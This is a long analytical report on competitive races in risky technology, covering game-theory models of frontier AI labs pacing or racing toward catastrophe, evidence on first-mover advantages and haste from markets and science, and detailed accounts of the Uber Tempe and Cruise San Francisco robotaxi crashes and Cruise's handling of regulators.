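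Faster news of a rival's stop can make disaster more likely when trust is low. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow. But it also makes it less risky to keep going until the rival's stop is confirmed, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. In the example with the higher hazard, two firms that put the chance of a rational rival at 8% can stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 years, and can stop one after the other if it takes less than about 0.6 years. At delays between these two values, they always race to disaster.

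All this assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping only prevents the risk from rising further. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then have no reason to stop if the hazard is severe but does not rise as the technology advances. They also show that raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms that already face a high risk of ruin have little future profit to protect.

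### Pacing while safety catches up

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety, which represents factors such as the state of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or behind the safety level. If it gets ahead, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk lasts until safety catches up, even if the firms pause. Pacing means advancing more slowly than a firm could so that safety keeps up.

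A firm's profit grows at rate *α* when it advances at full speed and shrinks at rate *β* when its rival advances at full speed, with *α* larger than *β*. If two firms race side by side, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace themselves at a fraction *g* of full speed, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*).

An income that starts at 1 and grows at rate *k* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) today, and a constant hazard *λ* is added to *r*, as *q* was in the worked example. Starting level with each other and with safety, each firm can therefore expect:

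joint pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

joint racing = 1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, that is, when *r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*). The discount rate cancels, leaving

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and racing together would raise profits by 4% a year, pacing is worthwhile once the hazard reaches 2% a year.

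**Passing that level does not end the race.** Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose *α* is 10% and *β* is 6%, which gives the same difference of 4%. There are then three regions:

| Hazard while ahead of safety | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing; the firms cannot sustain joint pacing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing; permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

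The two limits differ because when both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but avoids the damage that its rival's faster progress would have done. A leader that slows down alone gives up the same growth without avoiding that damage, so slowing down is worthwhile for it only at a higher hazard.

With a 4% annual risk of disaster and a 5% discount rate, the outcome is worth about 33 years of current profit if both firms pace themselves and only 20 if both race. Yet if each firm expects the other to race, both will, with a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. To avoid this, each needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, and neither can create that reason just by preferring restraint.

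Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In a version of the model where firms see each other's progress only after a delay, one firm can build a lead before the other responds. With the numbers above, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 29 years if the hazard is 4%, about six years if it is 2.5%, and about one year if it is 2.1%. When the hazard is close to the threshold, a firm may therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator report on its unreleased models. Armstrong's result that knowledge of rivals adds danger comes from a race in which no team can respond to another's restraint.

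The model is probably too pessimistic about pacing, which would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of the harm a disaster does to everyone else as well as their own lost profits. It is more optimistic in assuming that both firms know the hazard and can see where the safety level is. Two firms that disagree about whether the hazard is 1% or 4% would disagree about whether pacing pays.

### One attempt at realistic numbers

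Gan modelled three frontier AI labs, companies developing the most capable general AI models, as they pass through a dangerous period. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

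A month's delay leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the total hazard of the period. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, waiting another month is worthwhile if it cuts this hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab would wait only for a cut of at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the risk of losing the prize, but part of it arises because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds.

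| | Computing power spent on capability research | Dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that rivals respond when one firm credibly commits to going slowly, but Gan's figures suggest that the response may be too weak to rely on.

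The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also used the scenario's judgement that strict safety regulation would cut the risk to 40% to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. He assumed that the prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain, then adjusted the value of a head start until racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research. The model therefore estimates what a common rule would change if labs raced this fast, but it isn't evidence that they will.

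The 6% also depends on an extreme policy in which labs all but halt capability research for almost six years while safety research continues. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to danger, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule.

Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and the common rule still lowered it to about 4%. But the calibration fails in some plausible cases. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes labs settle on 50%. When Gan kept the original value, they spent the maximum possible, 95%. The calibration also fails if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, because impatience and the shared hazard alone then push labs past 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates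 of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a race at full speed, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but someone who thinks even the full-speed risk is under 12% cannot use these results.

### The prize for being first

Gan's results are also sensitive to the size of the prize. If the prize makes up a quarter instead of half of what the labs stand to gain, and a head start improves the odds as before, racing labs spend 8% of their computing power on capability research and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. If the prize makes up three quarters, they spend 95% and the probability is 81%.

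All of these models take the size of the prize as given. Armstrong and colleagues include it in *e*, Fudenberg and Koh include it in *α* and *β*, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms believe being first is enormously valuable. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on competition between countries as well as companies, disputes that assumption, arguing that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its advocates suppose and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Settling how large the benefits are requires evidence from markets in which someone did arrive first.

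## Evidence from racing experiments and from other industries

In the early 1990s, most published studies of new markets favoured entering first. Many of them used PIMS, a private database in which managers described their own businesses. The pioneers in it had an average market share of 29%, and almost half of them led their markets. A study based on another database estimated that the second brand to enter would get 71% of the pioneer's share and the third 58%.

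Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that such figures were too high because both databases covered only businesses that had survived, an error known as survivor bias. Suppose ten firms each pioneer a market, five go bankrupt and five end up with a 30% share. The survivors average 30%, but a firm deciding whether to pioneer should expect 15%. Managers may also remember a successful firm as a pioneer when it was not one. In PIMS, managers classed 52% of all businesses as pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

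### Counting the pioneers that failed

To avoid both errors, Golder and Tellis searched 450 articles and 125 books for accounts written while each market was forming. They studied 50 product categories and identified the first firm to sell the product in 36 of them.

| | Pioneers in PIMS | First sellers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
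| Led the market at the time of the study | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

A firm counted as failed if it no longer sold the product under its original brand name. Failures explain about half of the gap between 29% and 10%, since the surviving pioneers averaged 19%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to firms mistaken for pioneers. For example, 3M entered the copying machine market nine years before Xerox, which many people think was first. In markets that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for five years.

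The choice of markets probably doesn't explain these results. Nineteen of the 36 markets either came from a list of long-lived leading brands or had a famous pioneer, which should have made pioneers look better.

The early leaders in the last column are the firms with the largest market share when sales first grew quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and had a low failure rate, but this is not strong evidence for waiting. Golder and Tellis selected these firms because they had already succeeded, so their failure rate is also subject to survivor bias. A firm deciding whether to wait needs the failure rate of all later entrants, including the forgotten ones, which the study does not report.

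Golder and Tellis describe a study of Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976 that compared first and second entrants. The first newspaper outlived the second in successful markets, but the two survived equally long when unsuccessful markets were included. The 47% failure rate may therefore reflect the risk of entering a new market more than the risk of entering first.

Pioneers may also do better than their market shares suggest. A firm that has a market to itself for five years can earn a good return before it fails, and a small chance of dominating a huge market may justify the risk. Golder and Tellis measured market share and had no data on profits.

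### When pioneers keep their lead

Even when failed firms are counted, pioneers may do well only because stronger firms choose to enter early. Waymo had both an early start and a rich parent company, and there are too few robotaxi companies for any statistical method to separate their effects.

Golder and Tellis cite a 1985 study of consumer goods by Robinson and Fornell. Pioneers had the usual 29% market share, but after adjusting for product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors, the effect of pioneering was slightly negative and no longer statistically significant. The pioneers may simply have been better firms. Or going first may have helped them build better products, in which case adjusting for quality removes part of the advantage of going first.

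The answer also depends on how we define the market. Xerox entered office copying late but pioneered copying on plain paper. Waymo is a pioneer if the market is driverless rides, but a late entrant if the market is rides ordered through an app, which Uber sold for years before Waymo did.

According to Golder and Tellis, Lieberman and Montgomery's review *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) lists reasons why pioneers keep or lose their lead. A pioneer can keep its lead by staying ahead in technology or by securing scarce assets before its rivals do. It can lose its lead if followers copy its technology cheaply, if the technology or customers' needs change, or if it responds too slowly. Scarce assets look like weak protection for a robotaxi pioneer, since a state can license any number of companies.

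A later study of 36 product categories, *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later technology was much better than early technology. In the 12 categories with data on customers' tastes, pioneers did better where customers cared more about variety and worse where they cared more about quality. Both findings suggest that robotaxi pioneers are at a disadvantage, because the technology is still improving and passengers care about safety, although software updates reduce that disadvantage.

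Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) point out in *Late Mover Advantage* that late entrants can also win by finding a better market position or by innovating. Nestlé's Taster's Choice, for example, overtook Maxim, the first freeze-dried coffee.

Some evidence favours early movers. Golder and Tellis cite studies of two prescription-drug markets and seven segments of the cigarette market in which pioneers kept an advantage for a long time. Market leaders also tend to keep their lead. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983. But in the 12 of these markets where Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer, only Crisco shortening had both pioneered its market and kept the lead. If robotaxis follow this pattern, being the largest company when demand takes off will matter more than having sold the first ride.

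### What second place is worth

Pioneers and followers in these studies often sold different products, years apart. Scientists who race to publish the same discovery allow a closer comparison. Structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional protein shapes they work out in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps each one hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used its records to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either knew the result.

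The finishing order was hard to predict, though not random, and unknown laboratories often beat famous ones. This makes it less likely that the winners did well only because they were better scientists.

Losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44% of the two papers' combined total, and were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65% of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%, fewer than the team it had beaten.

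Five years after losing a race, scientists on losing teams were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. Even the losing teams in these races had finished their research, so the figures understate the harm of being overtaken earlier. Teams that lost before depositing their structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit it, partly because they added new material to compensate.

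In the earlier worked example, care became the better choice once the runner-up received more than half of the winner's prize. Losing papers here received 79% as many citations as winning ones. But the 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a losing paper to get only 41% as many. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

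The prize here was citations rather than profits, and the halfway point came from invented accident rates. Still, people who overestimate the prize by this much could take a shortcut that the real prize would not justify. Robotaxi executives may have made the same mistake, but we can't tell without knowing what they expected second place to be worth.

### Who tries hardest

Harris and Vickers showed that, in theory, the leader of an uncertain race works harder than the follower. Zizzo (2002) tested their model in a patent-race experiment and found only limited support. Leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers did not give up as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they advanced, so the tie may not have been the cause.

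In the experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) assigned the head starts themselves and made research progress independent of chance. A player's initial lead therefore had nothing to do with skill, as it can when firms choose when to enter. In each round, a player could buy no progress, one step or two steps, and two steps cost four times as much as one. If both players bought at least one step, each received an extra step, representing what companies learn from each other.

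The 94 volunteers ran 470 races. Players who started two or four steps ahead won about 95% of the time, which is strong evidence that a head start helps when progress is certain and nobody has accidents. Tied players bought about 1.7 steps a round, leaders about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. This order matches the theory, but many volunteers who were two or more steps behind kept buying steps, while followers in the model give up at once when they are that far behind.

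Close races also reduced the players' combined earnings. On the longer course, two players who started level and both sprinted to the finish would earn 10.4 units between them. If one started two steps ahead and the other quit immediately, the pair would earn 17.2. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they approached the finish. If the technology is also most dangerous at the end of the race, that is discouraging for companies that hope to agree on a slower pace.

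Evidence from real innovation races is scarce. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) name three notable exceptions: Cockburn and Henderson (1994) on drug research, Thompson and Kuhn (2020) on patent races, and Lerner on disk drives.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk-drive makers behind the technological leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker when there were many entrants or when firms made drives for their own use. In both cases, a firm has less reason to watch a particular rival. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies, by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, that also found more effort among challengers.

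This is the reverse of what Kassab and Xie's volunteers did, perhaps because a market leader already has something to sell. Igami fitted a model to data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and found that established firms were slow to innovate because new drives took sales from their old ones. Those lost sales explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between established firms and new entrants. Leaders in the experiment had no existing sales to protect, and Waymo has no older taxi business to protect, so it may have more reason to keep pushing than a typical market leader.

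A lead in disk drives was also less secure when the technology was new. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on the industry from 1977 to 1997 and found that small firms introduced new generations of drives, while leadership in mature generations lasted.

None of these studies measured safety. A company that is behind can catch up by inventing something better or by dropping a safety check, and a record of new disk drives shows only the inventions.

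### Shortcuts in an experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers played companies racing in pairs. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, while each move paid only 0.6 to 2.4 units.

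The winner's chance of losing all their earnings rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and in a nine-round race it carried a risk of only 10% even in the group with the 90% maximum.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their two main hypotheses, recording them before they analysed the data, but neither held. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The first result is surprising because the higher risk should have changed the best way to play. Among the four simple strategies the researchers analysed, the only equilibrium at 90% was to start Safe and then copy the rival, whereas at 60% players did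 better by starting Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% group later, expecting a clearer contrast. But from the second round onwards, neither riskier group differed significantly from it in an analysis that accounted for how each race had gone.

The remaining results are exploratory. The researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed, which makes chance findings more likely. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern linked a player's choice to the rival's previous move. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This is an association, since both players' earlier moves also influenced what they did next.

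The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. Earlier contest experiments give the title some support. Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in those experiments often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize.

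Race winners had played Unsafe somewhat more often than losers, but the rules of the game guarantee this. Both players make the same number of moves, and an Unsafe move goes half a step further, so whoever is ahead at the end must have made more Unsafe moves. The difference is therefore not evidence that taking shortcuts is worthwhile.

A setback also affected only the player who had it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one player's shortcut could ruin both. Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, so players who expected to lose had little to lose by taking shortcuts. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can have a fatal crash even when it is far behind its competitors.

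Every volunteer had a rival, so we don't know how often people would have played Unsafe without one. The volunteers knew the exact risk of each move, which a company has to guess. A company also has months to think and engineers who can object. These differences could make a company either more or less careful than the volunteers.

### Haste and quality in structural biology

Structural biology provides better evidence of how haste affects professional work. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein examined 20,434 newly solved protein structures. The Protein Data Bank records objective measures of the structures' quality, such as the finest detail the experimental data can show. Hill and Stein used each protein's characteristics to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared the most promising structures with the least promising.

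A structure at the 90th percentile of promise was 60% more likely to involve a race than one at the 10th. Scientists finished the more promising structure more than two months sooner, and its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Structures of promising proteins might be lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive US government funding to map a wide variety of proteins and have less need to publish first. Quality fell with promise in these groups too, but less steeply. The difference between the two kinds of team suggests that competition made scientists finish the most promising structures over four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This may be an underestimate, because the structural-genomics groups probably cared somewhat about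 publishing first.

A survey experiment gave similar results. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied the chance that another team was working on it. Those who thought a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who thought it unlikely. They also planned fewer quality checks, but the difference was only 3.4%, perhaps because people were reluctant to admit that they would skip a check, or because they would do every check less thoroughly instead. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in almost all of them.

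Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Taking more care the first time would have been cheaper. The argument that a company can cut corners to win and fix the problems later depends on repairs being cheap, which they were not in this field.

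A scientist who hurried could publish a rough structure, keep the credit for being first and leave another team to pay for a better one. A robotaxi company is less able to pass on the cost of a serious crash, because a regulator can suspend its permit and stop its income.

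## How the Uber and Cruise programmes ended

Cars run by Uber and Cruise each hit a pedestrian, and both programmes later closed, so critics of the race to deploy often cite them together. The usual account is that haste caused each crash and that the crash then ended the programme. Either claim can be true without the other, since a car may crash for reasons unrelated to haste, and a programme may survive a crash but close later because money has run short.

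### Uber takes the second person out of the car

Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in 2015, six years after Google began its project. In February 2018, Waymo took Uber to trial, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. Waymo's lawyers showed the jury messages that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who had run Uber's programme, had sent to Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive. Levandowski called the contest a race in which "second place is first looser" (his spelling) and wanted to "take all the shortcuts we can find". The companies settled within a week.

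These messages are weak evidence about the crash. The trial concerned stolen technology, so the shortcuts may have had nothing to do with safety. Both men had left their posts by the end of June 2017, before Uber made the change most relevant to the crash.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, and a colleague in the passenger seat recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber fitted a tablet that made the recording easier and gave both jobs to the safety driver. Uber told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, that the change was an operational decision that allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles, according to the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*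 (2019). With one person per car, the same staff can keep up to twice as many cars on the road.

Some Uber employees warned managers that people working alone would struggle to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people per test car (Fortune, 2019). Uber was hurrying to collect test miles rather than sell rides. In November 2017 it stopped carrying passengers in its test cars to concentrate on development.

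### The other missing safeguards

Uber's test cars were Volvo XC90s, which come with automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians. Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. These were real technical obstacles, but once the crash gave Uber a strong enough reason, its engineers removed them within nine months by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority.

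When only hard braking could prevent a collision, Uber's software also waited for one second, in case it had made a mistake or the safety driver took over. It did not warn the driver that the wait had begun. If the crash was unavoidable by the end of that second, even at the maximum braking Uber allowed, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber chose this design because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

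The safety driver was therefore the main protection in an emergency, yet ATG had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. ATG dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Its managers had good reason to expect that other drivers were using phones unnoticed.

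### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian known to have died after being hit by a self-driving car. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data, including readings from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

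| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software interpreted Herzberg, and what it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead; classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects an unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | A stationary vehicle |
| 3.9 | 45 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between a vehicle and an unknown object |
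| 2.6 | 45 | A stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | 45 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | The wait ends; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39 | The safety driver turns the wheel |

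The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new object that was either stationary or would follow its lane like a vehicle. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although safety drivers met them routinely and trained for such encounters. Uber's fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

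An attentive safety driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and the NTSB judged that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Volvo simulated what its disabled braking system would have done, varying Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, even with 1.2 seconds left, immediate braking at Uber's permitted maximum would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. This assumes the brakes reached full force instantly. Real brakes need time, and Uber limited how abruptly its software could apply them (a limit it later quadrupled), so the impact speed would have been higher than that.

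The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed ATG for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and failing to guard against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The board traced all three failures to ATG's inadequate safety culture. It listed two other contributing factors, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which may have resulted from drug-impaired judgement.

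### Uber returns slowly, then leaves

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the next day. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later, and Uber closed the Tempe operation in May. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. If the safety driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber had also created a separate safety department and stopped its software from discarding an object's earlier positions. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the software it had by September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

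The programme moved much more slowly as ATG made these improvements. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, ATG was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It did not expect to have a full safety-management system in place until 2024.

In December 2020, Uber transferred its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and invested $400 million in the company. Uber received a stake of about 26% in Aurora in return, but no cash. Uber's chief executive joined Aurora's board.

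### How much of Uber's failure came from haste

The link between haste and the Tempe crash is fairly well documented. Uber removed the second person so it could run more cars. The NTSB found that this gave the safety driver more to do and took away someone who might have spotted the danger or reminded her to watch the road. It is hard to imagine her watching television for the whole trip with a colleague beside her. Uber's spokesman said the second person had been there purely to handle data, but that job included recording unusual events on the road, which required watching it.

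The safety driver broke a clear rule, and even a cautious company can hire someone who ignores instructions. But a testing programme should expect some safety drivers to stop paying attention. ATG had already caught 18 drivers using phones, and psychologists have long known that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Uber nevertheless reduced its protection against inattention just as it was relying on safety drivers most.

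Other failures seem due more to inexperience than to haste. ATG's head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no background in safety management. A slower company with the same habits could have had the same kind of crash, though probably later, because it would have driven fewer miles. Money may also have mattered, since a car with one person in it costs less to run.

Uber's switch to one person per car did not save time. The company tested that way for about five months before the crash, then spent nine months off public roads. When it resumed, its cars carried two people each and drove more slowly than before.

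The evidence that the crash ended the programme is weaker. ATG survived for 33 months after it. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to invest $1 billion in ATG at a valuation of $7.25 billion, so these investors still thought the unit had a future.

During the pandemic, customers spent about 75% less on Uber rides in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, and the company cut about 25% of its staff that May. The day after the Aurora announcement, Uber also agreed to transfer Elevate, its air-taxi unit, to Joby Aviation and to invest $75 million in Joby. Elevate had not had a comparable crash, so Uber clearly had other reasons to shed expensive projects that were years from profit.

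The crash still left ATG in a poor position when money ran short. Its cars had been driving around a one-mile loop a year earlier, and it had no fares to offset its costs. But it might not have earned much without the crash either, since even Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the general public until October 2020. Most likely, Uber gave up the unit because of its losses and the pandemic, and the crash made that decision easier.

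### Cruise's push for scale

Cruise was much closer to a working business than Uber's programme had been, because it was already charging for driverless rides. General Motors (GM) had bought control of Cruise in 2016 and owned about 80% of it by 2023. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt took over as chief executive after Dan Ammann left at the end of 2021. Ammann had disagreed with GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, about when Cruise should sell shares to the public.

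Mathews (2024), who interviewed 11 former employees and contractors, gives the best account of Cruise's hurry. People who worked there in 2023 described Vogt as intensely focused on scale. One said that Cruise had set a target of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of the year and that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment.

Former Cruise staff disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One said they were not, and that employees had said so at the time, describing cars that froze in the middle of intersections and failed to detect objects close to the ground. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles and tens of thousands of miles with safety drivers, and that in the early days small problems could halt the whole fleet. The two accounts could both be true if standards slipped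 as the fleet grew. But they are anonymous recollections from people whose company had since collapsed into scandal, and are much weaker evidence than Uber's explanation to the NTSB.

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car drove through a green light and collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring the car's passenger. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise kept planning launches in Los Angeles and other cities, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

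Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Cruise put driverless deployment ahead of two precautions: keeping safety drivers in the cars while the technology was still developing, and making a car that had hit a pedestrian wait for a remote employee's approval before moving again. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because city officials and the public had complained about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, the pressure came partly from outside the company.

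### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. Moments later, a woman began crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She first spent 2.6 seconds crossing the Cruise car's lane, while the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at almost 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

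Cruise said in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her". But in the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, the engineering firm Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if its software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She entered the car's lane at that moment, so the software would have had to respond instantly. It took about half a second, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

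Attentive people typically need more than a second to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver who first reacted when the woman landed in the lane could not have avoided hitting her. But the car could have been going more slowly by then. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) argues that accelerating towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk was inconsistent with California's traffic rules, which require drivers to slow down or otherwise take care. The car was also tracking the woman and the Nissan on paths that could lead to a collision, but its software was not designed to consider that two other road users might hit each other.

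The Cruise car's left front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and the car stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, because the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull out of traffic after one. The car dragged her for 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until a spinning wheel triggered a fault response that stopped it with a rear wheel on her legs. Without that response it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view throughout. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

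### What Cruise told regulators

GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response to the crash. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging by the morning after the crash, including some of those who would brief officials that day. Notes from one preparatory meeting called the dragging "the biggest issue".

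Cruise nevertheless decided to play officials a video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, from seeing it properly. Neither asked about the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not mention it. The city's police, fire and transport officials, who had no power to license or suspend robotaxis, saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

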